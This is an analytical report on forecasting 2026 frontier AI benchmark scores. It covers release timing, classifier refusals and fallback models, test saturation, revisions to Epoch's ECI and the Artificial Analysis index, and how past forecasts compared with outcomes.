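*The AI Model the Government Pulled 3 Days After Launch* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that the US government had Claude Fable 5 withdrawn three days after its launch. The suspension lasted about 18 days, during which Epoch stopped testing the model. A suspension doesn't lower the frontier score, because it can't undo a release, but it can prevent the testing needed to score a new model. In June there was plenty of time to catch up, and Epoch had a score for the model by July. The same suspension starting on 20 December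 would have lasted into January.

Many launches then followed, but none set a new record. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counts releases from SpaceXAI, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot AI between 8 and 16 July. Claude Fable 5 kept first place on the AA Index throughout, though its lead shrank from four points to one. On the ECI, the highest-scoring new model of the summer, Claude Opus 5, fell 0.9 points short of the record. A forecaster who correctly predicted a busy July and therefore expected a higher top score would have been wrong.

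Two models set new records in the first three days of September. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on the 1st, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) dates GPT-6 Astra to the 3rd. A question about the best model released by 31 August would have resolved at 162.5, but a deadline of 3 September would have raised that to 166 by Lee's figures, or 167 by another of Epoch's posts.

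Three days therefore changed the answer by 3.5 to 4.5 points, or three to four months of progress at 14 points a year. Re-estimation probably accounts for a small part of the difference, since GPT-5.6 Sol also rose from 161.06 in the September table to 162 in Lee's figures. The deadline for Metaculus's question on the top AA Index score was 31 August, just too early to include either model. A forecaster could have judged the pace of progress well and still scored poorly, whether the deadline fell just before or just after the releases.

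Eight models came out in ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, on the 9th. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th, Hydrogen on the 12th and Neon on the 18th. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on the 16th, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on the 17th.

Some of these dates are uncertain. Hindustan Times describes Fable 5.2 as arriving after Gemini 4 Carbon, but TecAdmin dates Carbon a day after Fable 5.2. Anthropic's launch material compared the two models, so some testers probably had Carbon before the 10th. If TecAdmin's date is right, Carbon can't have set a missing record between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, although Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, still could have. The judge of a question with a 9 November deadline would have had to decide what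 counts as a release.

### Refusals during testing

A model released on time can also score below its ability because it declines some of the test questions. Claude Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. The share was often higher in benchmark tests because they contain far more advanced science than ordinary use does.

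Evaluators who connect their own software to the model, however, get a plain refusal unless they switch on the fallback to Opus 4.8. They therefore have to choose between counting a refusal as a failure and accepting an answer from a weaker model. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, published scores both ways. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports its results, along with those of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks.

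| Test | With answers from Opus 4.8 | Other way of counting |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (professional tasks) | 75.14% | 74.92% (refusals count as failures) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% (refusals count as failures) |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks) | 22.0% | 22.8% (only tasks Fable 5 did alone) |

The choice hardly affects the Vals Index, but on GPQA Diamond it moves Claude Fable 5 from 2nd place to 94th. On Agents' Last Exam, the safeguards interrupted about 35% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over. The two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty, so the gap isn't a clean measure of the switch's effect.

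Artificial Analysis counts fallback answers from Opus 4.8 toward Claude Fable 5's score. At launch, Opus 4.8 supplied the answers for about 8% of the tasks in the index, ranging from 2% on GDPval-AA, a test of office work, to 9% on the factual questions of AA-Omniscience (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the version of the index used then, and Opus 4.8 scored about 62. If the fallback answers had counted as failures, and Opus 4.8 had done about as well on those tasks as on the rest, Claude Fable 5's score would have dropped by about 5 points, putting it below Opus 4.8.

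The effect of refusals on the ECI depends on how Epoch and the outside leaderboards it uses treat them. Suppose a model has ten equally weighted results of about 50%, on tests with a slope of 0.1. If it refuses 35% of the tasks on one test and they count as failures, that result drops to 32.5% and the model's ECI score falls by about 0.7 points. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by a similar margin, 0.77 points. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, which limits the effect, but it contains science questions.

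A developer can loosen its classifiers at any time. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic claims Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. Fewer refusals may have added a little to Fable 5.2's ECI score, though hardly enough to explain a rise of several points.

### How long a record lasts

A forecast made close to the deadline depends mainly on whether another record will arrive before the year ends. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year. The lead then changed 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. These changes include one OpenAI model overtaking another, so they measure how often the top score rises, not how often a new company takes the lead.

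The simplest calculation treats records as events that arrive at random at a constant rate λ per day. The probability of at least one record in d days is then

P = 1 − e^(−λd)

The lead changed 17 times in the 831 days from 29 February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus took it, to 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 did, so λ is 0.0205 per day. At that rate, the expected number of records in the 27 days from 4 to 31 December is 0.55, and the chance of at least one is 42%.

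The median gives a lower answer. If the rate is constant, stays at the top follow an exponential distribution, and λ = ln 2 ÷ median. A median of 49 days gives a λ of 0.0141 and a chance of 32%.

The two results would agree if the stays were exponentially distributed. An exponential distribution has many short stays and a few very long ones, which pull its mean well above its median, so a median of 49 days would imply a mean of 71. In Epoch's September table, the 16 completed stays between those two dates had a mean of 52 days, because none lasted longer than o1's 104. Their standard deviation was 25 days, about half that of an exponential distribution with the same mean. Records have arrived more regularly than random events would, so converting the median into a rate by assuming an exponential distribution underestimates how often they occur.

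Counting past windows avoids any assumption about the distribution. If a 27-day window starts on each of the 831 days, 417 of the windows (50%) contain a record. This is higher than 42% because evenly spaced records leave fewer long gaps. But the windows overlap heavily, and the period has room for only about 30 that don't overlap.

Regular spacing also means the age of the current record matters. On 4 December, Claude Fable 5.2 had been out for 25 days. Fourteen of the 16 earlier stays at the top lasted at least that long, and seven of those 14 ended within the next 27 days, which again gives a 50% chance of a new record. If GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly ahead on unrounded scores, the current record is only 17 days old, and the same count gives 6 out of 15, or 40%.

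| Calculation | Chance of a new record, 4–31 December |
|---|---|
| Median stay of seven weeks, exponential | 32% |
| Current record 17 days old | 40% |
| 17 changes of lead in 831 days | 42% |
| Current record 25 days old | 50% |
| All past 27-day windows | 50% |

The 32% is the least reliable of these figures because it assumes a distribution that doesn't fit the data. The others support a starting value of 40% to 50%, before considering what the companies have recently done.

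Claude Fable 5 led for 84 days before Fable 5.1 replaced it, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Adding this lead to the windows only lowers the 50% to 49%.

### Grouped launches and the rest of December

All of these calculations treat the companies as a single source of record scores. In practice, each company needs time between flagships, and one that expects a competitor's launch can bring its own forward or hold it back until it can claim the lead. Customers' budgets and conferences may also draw launches to the same weeks. The groups of launches in July, September and November 2026 are hard to explain as coincidence.

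Grouping lowers the chance of at least one record in a given period, even if the average number stays the same. Suppose records always came in pairs a few days apart. An average of 0.55 records in 27 days would then mean 0.28 pairs, and the chance of at least one record would drop from 42% to 24%. The record history up to June 2026 has no such pairs, since the shortest stay at the top was 16 days. September's pair may reflect closer competition or just chance.

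The companies' past release intervals are more informative. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* dates the launches of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 to April, July and early September 2026. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2, successive launches were 77, 56 and 75 days apart. Anthropic's Fable models came 84 and 69 days apart. If both companies keep to these intervals, the next OpenAI flagship will arrive between 12 January and 2 February 2027, and the next Fable between 17 January and 1 February.

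Google has also just updated its model range. *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) calls Gemini 4 Carbon Google's most powerful model, and Artificial Analysis found only a small further gain with Neon. According to thezvi, Sam Altman has said OpenAI will prioritize making its models nicer to work with in upcoming releases. This could matter a great deal to users without raising the ECI.

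Relying too much on release schedules can mislead a forecaster. In 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro set a record on 11 December, four weeks after GPT-5.1. A forecaster might have expected few releases that month, because GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had all come out between 13 and 24 November. OpenAI may have had more reason to hurry then than it does now, because GPT-5.1 was more than 3 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra is level with its main rival. o1 also set a record on 17 December 2024, but no model did so in December 2023.

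A forecaster can include news about particular companies by giving each one a separate probability:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Here p is the chance that a company releases a model in time, that the model beats the current record, and that its score counts. If three companies have the same p, each needs a p of 17% for the chance of at least one record to be 42%. If one of them announces a pause that lasts beyond the deadline, that chance falls to 30%. If one instead announces a flagship for mid-December, and the forecaster gives it a 50% chance of setting a counted record, the chance of at least one record rises to 65%. The formula assumes that the companies act independently, so it overstates this chance if they tend to launch together.

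An announced launch should therefore change the estimate considerably, but it doesn't guarantee a release. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, had a planned release month and never came out. Pauses need similar care, because a finished model may still launch during a pause in training but not during a pause in deployment.

The evaluation lag also shortens the part of December in which a release can count. If Epoch needs ten days to score a new model, only models released by the 21st will have a score by year-end, and the 42% falls to 29%. Early access for Epoch, or a judge who accepts late scores, would reverse most of that drop.

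As of 4 December, about a 30% chance of a new counted record seems reasonable. This is below the historical rate because every large American developer has recently launched a model, but it allows for another surprise like GPT-5.2 Pro. The top score, rounded, is 174, just below the 175–180 bucket, so a small improvement could change the answer to the Manifold question. About three-quarters of past records beat the previous one by at least a point, so the chance that a new model raises the score to 175 or higher is a little over 20%.

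## How saturated tests and index revisions change the score

The published top score can change even when no company releases a model, because publishers replace tests that have become too easy, correct faulty ones and recalculate old scores. An upward revision of one ECI point could change the answer to the Manifold question.

### When tests become too easy

A test is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. In a weighted average, saturation looks like a slowdown in progress. Suppose every test in an index has the same difficulty and a slope of 0.1. If a model's ECI score starts at that difficulty and rises in steps of 10 points, its average goes from 50 to 73, 88, 95 and 98. Each step represents the same progress, but the gains shrink from 23 points to 3. A forecaster who extended the early gains in a straight line would soon predict a score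 above 100. A real index flattens more gradually because its tests differ in difficulty.

The ECI has no maximum, so saturation makes its scores less certain instead of compressing them. The table shows how quickly a test with a slope of 0.1 stops being useful.

| Score on the test | Gain from 10 more ECI points | ECI range that rounds to this score | Tests needed to match one test at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
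| 50% | 23.1 percentage points | 0.4 points | 1 |
| 90% | 6.1 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 97% | 1.9 | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| 99% | 0.6 | 11.1 | 25 |

The last column assumes that the only error comes from the limited number of questions. For n questions and an expected score p, the variance of the implied ECI score is then

variance = 1 / (n × α² × p × (1 − p))

The variance of the capability estimate is smallest when a model scores 50% on a test, and it grows without limit as the score approaches 100%. A score that rounds to 100% gives a lower bound on the model's capability but no upper bound.

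The ECI scores of the best models therefore depend on the few tests they have not yet mastered. The 90% intervals in Epoch AI's September table widen from 3.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 5.1 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 6.4 for Claude Fable 5. Part of the widening comes from the best models' growing distance from the two fixed models, but saturation probably contributes too. Epoch can narrow the intervals by adding harder tests, but each addition can also change the scores of older models.

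### The AA Index in 2026

Artificial Analysis deals with saturation by replacing tests. When it launched version 4.0 of its index in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. GPT-5.2 led with 50, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro with 48. No model had become worse, and VentureBeat describes the change as a recalibration to restore room for improvement.

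Artificial Analysis's version history lists nine editions for 2026, four of which began in September. The table covers the main ones, with the leading model in brackets where the sources give it.

| Version | Start (2026) | Main changes | Top score before | Top score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | Tests of office work, factual knowledge and research physics replace AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro | 73 | 50 (GPT-5.2) |
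| 4.1 | 16 June | Harder command-line and customer-service tests, no IFBench, more weight on agents | 64.9 (Claude Fable 5) | 60 (Claude Fable 5) |
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | New AI graders for three tests, corrected customer-service test | 61 (Claude Opus 5) | 63 (Claude Opus 5) |
| 4.2 and 4.3 | September | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf, AutomationBench-AA and Terminal-Bench 4.0 come in, GPQA Diamond goes out | 63 (Claude Opus 5) | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) |
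| 5.0 | 28 October | Three new tests come in, four old ones go out, a harder version of CritPt | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

Saturation explains several of these changes. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench, a test of instruction following, in June because it no longer distinguished the leading models well enough, and removed GPQA Diamond in September for the same reason. Every test in version 4.0 had been changed or removed by version 5.0.

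The revisions also gave more weight to private questions, to make it harder to tune models to the tests. The share of the index that uses private questions or answers rose from 20% in version 4.1 to 40% in 4.2, 45% in 4.3 and 60% in 5.0.

Even a minor update can move the top score. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the graders in August, most models moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. Claude Opus 5 rose from 61 in July (Artificial Analysis, *Opus 5*, 2026) to 63 after the update. Both scores are rounded to whole numbers, so the actual rise was between 1 and 3 points.

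#### Why the versions don't join up

If a new version lowered every model's score by the same amount, a forecaster could add that amount back. But the drops differ. Claude Fable 5 lost about 5 points between versions 4.0 and 4.1, and Claude Opus 4.8 lost about 6. The July scores and those that Artificial Analysis published with version 4.3 show a similar spread:

| Model | Version 4.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
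|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 51 | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | −12 |

A revision can also change the number of points between the same two models. GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 4 points on version 4.2. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the lead at 6 points on version 4.3, which followed within days.

Version 5.0 left the top score at 58 but changed lower scores considerably. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored at least 42 on version 4.3 but only 32 on version 5.0. The gap between the leader and the strongest open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). The site suggests that private questions removed gains developers had made by tuning models to public ones. That is plausible, but Artificial Analysis also gave more weight to long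 practical tasks, and the two effects can't be separated using the total scores alone.

A graph that ignored the version numbers would show the top score falling from 73 at the end of 2025 to 65 in November 2026, even though the top ECI score rose by about 19 points in that time. It would also show Claude Fable 5's 64.9 in June as level with Claude Fable 5.2's 65 in November, although the two models are more than 11 points apart on the ECI.

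Statisticians who revise a price index often link the old and new series by adding up the changes within each version. Doing this for the AA Index gives a total rise of about 30 points: about 15 on version 4.0, 1 on 4.1, 7 on 4.3 and 7 on version 5. The 7 points on version 4.3 run from Claude Opus 5's 51 to Claude Opus 5.5's 58. The linked total has the right sign, but it adds points of different sizes, so it is a poor guide to how much faster or slower progress was than in 2025.

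Artificial Analysis now offers a separate Progress Index for comparing models over time. It launched the index with version 5.0 and, IT之家 reports, modelled it on the ECI. The Progress Index places the main language models released since November 2022 on one continuous scale, while the Intelligence Index remains the company's measure of the current frontier.

#### Questions that depend on the AA Index

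The Metaculus question about the top AA Index score on 31 August 2026 shows how much index revisions can affect the answer to such a question. Less than four weeks before the deadline, the change of graders raised the top score by about 2 points. Version 4.2 came out four days after the deadline, and by 9 September the published top score was 53. A deadline nine days later would therefore have lowered the answer by about 10 points, even though Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both came out in those nine days.

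Outsiders could hardly have predicted this timing. Artificial Analysis had held back updates to keep the index stable during the summer's launches, then brought parts of version 5 forward because frontier models were improving so quickly. Rapid progress therefore made a lower score more likely by leading Artificial Analysis to introduce harder tests sooner.

Questions about which model leads are less sensitive to revisions, but a revision can still change their answers. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra on version 4.2, and the two tied on version 4.3. A question that closed in early September could have had a clear winner or needed a tie-break rule, depending on the day.

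The wording of a forecasting question also matters more for the AA Index than for the ECI. The highest score "as of 31 December" and the highest score "reached during the year" are normally the same, because the frontier score is a running maximum. On the AA Index, they can differ by several points after a revision, since an old version may have produced higher scores than the current one.

### Re-estimation of the ECI

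Epoch AI keeps the ECI on one scale and recalculates old scores instead of issuing numbered versions. These recalculations change scores less than the AA Index's revisions do, but the changes are harder to notice.

| Model | Earlier score | Later score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 (data to December 2025) | 153.06 (September 2026) | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159 (spring 2026) | 161.71 (September) | +2.7 |
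| Claude Fable 5 | 161 (July) | 162.48 (September) | +1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 159 (July) | 161.59 (September) | +2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 (September) | 169 (November) | +2 |

Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159* reports the model's first score. That score is right at the lower end of the 90% interval that Epoch later gave the model. A forecaster who treated 159 as final in the spring would have underestimated the top score by more than a new record typically adds.

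Re-estimation can also change which models count as having set a record. GPT-6 Astra's score was 167 when Claude Opus 5.5 narrowly passed it in early October. By November, Epoch listed GPT-6 Astra at 169, so whether Claude Opus 5.5 still counts as having set a record depends on how much its own score rose.

#### Why old scores move

Epoch attributes these changes to the joint fit in general but doesn't explain each one. New results can alter a test's estimated difficulty or slope, and so change the scores of older models.

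The 2.7-point change is larger than the slight shifts Epoch AI expects. Other changes between spring and autumn could have added to it. Epoch corrected FrontierMath in June and added seven benchmarks in July. New models also collect more results over time, and the early results may be less reliable. When Epoch published GPT-5.5 Pro's first score, Tech Jacks Solutions noted that it was unclear whether Epoch had run the accompanying FrontierMath tests itself or taken the results from OpenAI.

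The switch to a Bayesian fit and the rule that takes each model's best result across settings are also possible explanations. Epoch's notes on the September data mention bootstrap samples, which come from refitting the index to randomly resampled data. This suggests the Bayesian fit may have been introduced later, in time to affect GPT-6 Astra's score in November but not GPT-5.5 Pro's in September.

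The two fixed models also make the top of the scale sensitive to small changes. If C is capability before scaling, Epoch's conversion amounts to

ECI = 150 + 20 × (C − C_GPT-5) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

If new data reduced the estimated distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by 5% and left the distance from GPT-5 to the best model unchanged, a best model at 162 would rise to 162.6, and one at 174 would rise to 175.3. The effect grows with the distance from GPT-5, so it will matter more each year unless Epoch anchors the scale to newer models.

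#### The effect on the 2026 result

The November revision raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 2 points to 169, so Claude Fable 5.2 raised the top score by about 5 points at most, not 7. The gain for the whole year is also smaller than the earlier figure of 18.9 points, which compares a November score with a September score for GPT-5.2 Pro. If the revision also raised GPT-5.2 Pro by 2 points, the yearly gain is about 17 points. If it instead stretched the scale above GPT-5, GPT-5.2 Pro rose by only 0.6 points and the yearly gain is about 18.3.

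The Manifold question depends on the score on 31 December, not on the comparison with last year. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2's unrounded score is exactly 174 in early December, and any change by the end of the month follows a normal distribution centred on zero. Without a new release, the chance of it reaching 175 is 16% if the standard deviation is 1 point and 31% if it is 2 points.

The root mean square of the five changes in the table is about 2 points. That is probably too high for a four-week period, because those changes took from several weeks to about nine months and large revisions are easier to notice than small ones. But Claude Opus 5's score moved by 2.6 points within six weeks of its release, and Claude Fable 5.2 is about as new as Opus 5 was then. A chance of around 20% seems reasonable.

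### Errors in the tests themselves

Errors in an index's tests also affect its scores. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems. An error doesn't necessarily cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, but when it does, the strongest models lose the most points.

If 10% of a test's official answers are wrong, a model that solves 40% of the problems scores 36%, and one that solves 80% scores 72%. On a test with a slope of 0.1, the true results would put the two models 17.9 ECI points apart, but the recorded results put them 15.2 apart. The full fit would offset part of this error by giving the test a lower slope. Correcting the answers should still tend to raise the best models relative to the rest, which may be one reason GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose after June.

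SWE-bench Verified had faults that could raise or lower scores. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of programming ability. It had audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can inflate their scores.

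The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%. Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9% would have been about 3 points below that practical maximum, rather than 19 points below 100%. The ECI formula sets the maximum at 100%, so a series of models stuck at 84% would count as evidence that their capability had stopped rising. The 84% limit is approximate because a faulty test may still accept some correct solutions.

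Epoch rated SWE-bench Verified as flawed in September. Removing a test from the fit changes scores, especially for models that did unusually well on it. If a model has ten equally informative results, and it scores 60% on one test where the formula predicts 50%, that result adds about 0.4 points to its ECI score, which it would lose if Epoch removed the test.

Grading errors affect the AA Index in proportion to each test's weight. If a test counts for 10% and its grader rejects correct answers to 5% of the questions, a model loses half a point. Before version 4.2, for example, the programming test SciCode counted correct code as a failure if it took more than 60 seconds to run. Artificial Analysis raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the results. Version 5.0.1 only corrected the grading of one physics test, CritPt v2.

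### Writing a question that survives a revision

A question writer can decide in advance how index revisions will count. The Manifold question accepts the latest official scores unless their meaning changes. This rule is simple, but forecasters bear the risk that routine re-estimation will change the scores.

#### A frozen version

A forecasting question can name one version of the index and ignore later ones. This keeps the meaning of the score fixed, but it only works if the publisher continues to test new models on the old version. Artificial Analysis generally doesn't. When it released version 4.1.1, it replaced the published scores of all models. Version 2.1 lasted one day in August 2025, and no version since February 2025 has lasted six months. A one-year question tied to a single version would probably have had no official answer.

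Outsiders can't easily fill the gap because they lack the private questions. Graders can also become unavailable. While version 4.0 was in use, Artificial Analysis had to replace the grader for GDPval-AA, its test of office work, after Gemini 3 Pro Preview went out of service. A frozen version is therefore practical for a forecasting question that lasts a few weeks, but hardly for one that lasts a year.

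#### A saved copy of the data

Epoch offers its September data for download, so a question writer can save the scores on the day the question opens and later use them to measure how much of a change came from re-estimation. The saved copy has no scores for later models, but an analyst could score a new model by keeping each saved test's difficulty and slope fixed and estimating only the model's capability.

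This method reduces precision. Under Epoch's difficulty and slope values for WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a model with an ECI score of 174 should score 91% on WeirdML and 99.8% on ARC-AGI. The saved copy may not include the harder tests that could measure such a model better. Someone also has to do the calculation, and forecasters have to trust it.

A simpler rule is to use the first score the publisher gives each model. Anyone can check that score against a dated copy, and later revisions don't change it. But this rule would have fixed GPT-5.5 Pro at 159, and it compares scores from different editions of the index, so one model could beat another only because Epoch scored it later.

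#### Anchor models

The question writer can ask for the best model's lead over a named older model in the same edition of the index, instead of the top score. One example is the lead over GPT-5.2 Pro on 31 December 2026. If a revision adds 2 points to both models' scores, the lead stays the same.

Anchors don't help when a revision changes the distances between models. Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on the AA Index grew from 2 points to 4 between versions 4.1 and 4.3. Two anchors correct for a revision that stretches all the distances equally, but the ECI already has two fixed models and its top scores still move. Anchors closer to the expected answer would reduce the problem but make the question harder to understand. The publisher must also keep scoring the anchor on new tests, so a model with downloadable weights is safer than one its developer may withdraw.

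#### A judge's discretion

A judge can deal with changes that nobody foresaw, such as a new scale or a missing score, but forecasters must then predict the judge's decisions as well as the models' scores. If a 1-point revision raises the top score from 174 to 175, the judge could accept the official number or try to undo the revision, and people who traded on the result might reasonably disagree about which is fair.

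Clear limits on the judge's discretion reduce this uncertainty. The rules could have the judge accept the official score unless the scores of models in both the opening and closing editions have shifted by a median of more than 3 points. In that case, the judge would subtract the median shift from the official score. The ECI changes so far would not trigger this correction. A revision like the AA Index's version 4.0 would, though subtracting one number would still not account for some models' scores shifting more than others.

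## How past forecasts compare with what happened

Very few forecasts of a composite index have officially resolved. Most evidence about how well people forecast AI progress comes from single benchmarks, which have a longer forecasting record.

### Early contests

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind to predict what AI benchmark scores would be in June 2022. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions. Its top score rose far faster than the forecasters had predicted, as a commenter pointed out on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

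Larger collections of questions show less dramatic errors. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organisation, reviewed 111 Metaculus questions about AI, 69 of which had clear outcomes by June 2023. It cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected slightly faster progress than occurred. The questions Open Philanthropy reviewed ran from six months to more than six years, so they are only loosely comparable with a one-year forecast.

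### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The 2025 survey from AI Digest is a closer match, because it asked about the best scores at the end of the following year. AI Digest recruited most of the 421 respondents through X and its own newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

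| Benchmark | Start | Start after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast gain ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research, expert = 1) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

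The last column uses the later starting value where there is one. Its median is 94%, so the respondents' forecast for the middle benchmark was very close to the actual gain. Their forecasts for the other benchmarks ranged from about half the actual gain to nearly twice as much.

#### Outdated starting values

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was running. Of the 413 forecasters on the leaderboard, the AI Futures Project counted 138 who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports that the later answers were generally more bullish. On FrontierMath, the earlier group's median was about 30% below the final score and the later group's was about 10% above it. These errors offset each other in the combined median of 40%, which was very close to the final score.

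AI Digest updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened, and some respondents still reasoned from 55% on SWE-bench Verified when o3 had already reached 71.7%. The starting value of 24% for FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own tests, but the outcome came from Epoch's, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%. Anyone who added an expected gain to 24% therefore started about 5 points too high.

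#### The miss on Cybench

Cybench consists of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low, the largest miss among the five benchmarks. Epoch's analyst read the few dozen written explanations and found two likely causes. Many respondents reasoned from the difficulty of the tasks and did not extrapolate from past scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because evidence that a model can carry out cyberattacks invites scrutiny.

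The starting value may also have been too low. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) notes that the organisers did not know about an evaluation by the US government's AI Safety Institute during the survey. When this forecast update came out, o3 still had no public Cybench score, but it had scored 58% on OpenAI's internal hacking tasks, compared with 23% for o1, so capability had risen well before the benchmark showed it.

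Anthropic ran only 39 of the 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them. With so few tasks, the score is imprecise. Solving one more or one fewer would have changed it by 2.6 percentage points, but the forecast missed by much more than that.

#### The overshoot on SWE-bench Verified

Respondents who forecast high scores on SWE-bench Verified had sensible reasons: programming suits reasoning models, companies work hard on this benchmark in particular, and scores often climb quickly once a test is partly solved. Epoch's analyst agreed with these arguments and was puzzled that the top score stopped at 80.9%. The analyst doubted that faulty problems were the cause, since other estimates put the error rate at 5% to 10%, and models had together solved 87% of the problems.

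OpenAI's February 2026 audit points to faulty problems as a better explanation. It implies that a model that can't pass the faulty tests can score at most about 84% in practice. The median forecast of 88% exceeded both that limit and the 87% of problems that at least one of Epoch's tested models had solved. A few respondents also forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the theoretical maximum averaged over its seven tasks.

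A major update to OSWorld in July, during the forecast year, altered most of its tasks. A forecaster who answered 60% was therefore predicting a score on a version of the test that had been replaced by December. About a tenth of the tasks also depend on live data from the web. Epoch corrected the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

#### Intervals and groups

Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 684 valid intervals contained the outcome, with rates from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. The OSWorld rate may have been calculated before its outcome was corrected. Fewer than half of the respondents gave valid intervals, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. The close match to 80% is also based on only five outcomes, because all the intervals for a benchmark are checked against the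 same one.

Epoch compared respondents who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The short-timeline group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores but was about as accurate. Its average accuracy score was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the other group, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 39% of the time.

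Optimism helped forecasters on some questions and hurt them on others. Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project finished 10th, 16th and 41st. They did particularly well on Cybench, but Vollmer overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo overestimated scores on RE-Bench. Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who now works at METR, came third despite overestimating scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

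In early 2025, four people on Metaculus put the year-end SWE-bench Verified score at 77.3%, closer to the outcome than the survey's 88%. Three people there forecast 52.3% on OSWorld, further from the outcome than the survey's 60%. Both forecasts had moved by at least 12 points in a week, so it is hard to tell their accuracy from luck.

Respondents' forecasts on the survey's other questions were less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The starting value was again out of date, at $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but even tripling the more current figure gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

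### Forecasts of the 2026 index scores

On 14 January 2026, Cotra published a median forecast of 169 for the top ECI score at the end of the year. She started from Gemini 3 Pro's 154 and noted that the index had recently grown by 15.5 points a year. The top score reached 174 in November, 5 points above her forecast. The year-end question was still open on 4 December, but 169 could be correct only if the scores were re-estimated much lower.

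About 1 of those 5 points came from an outdated starting value, since GPT-5.2 Pro had been out for a month and later received a score of 155.07. Re-estimating the index may account for another 1 or 2 points, which would leave only 2 or 3 for faster progress than she expected. A forecast that simply extended Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year also gave 169 and missed by the same amount.

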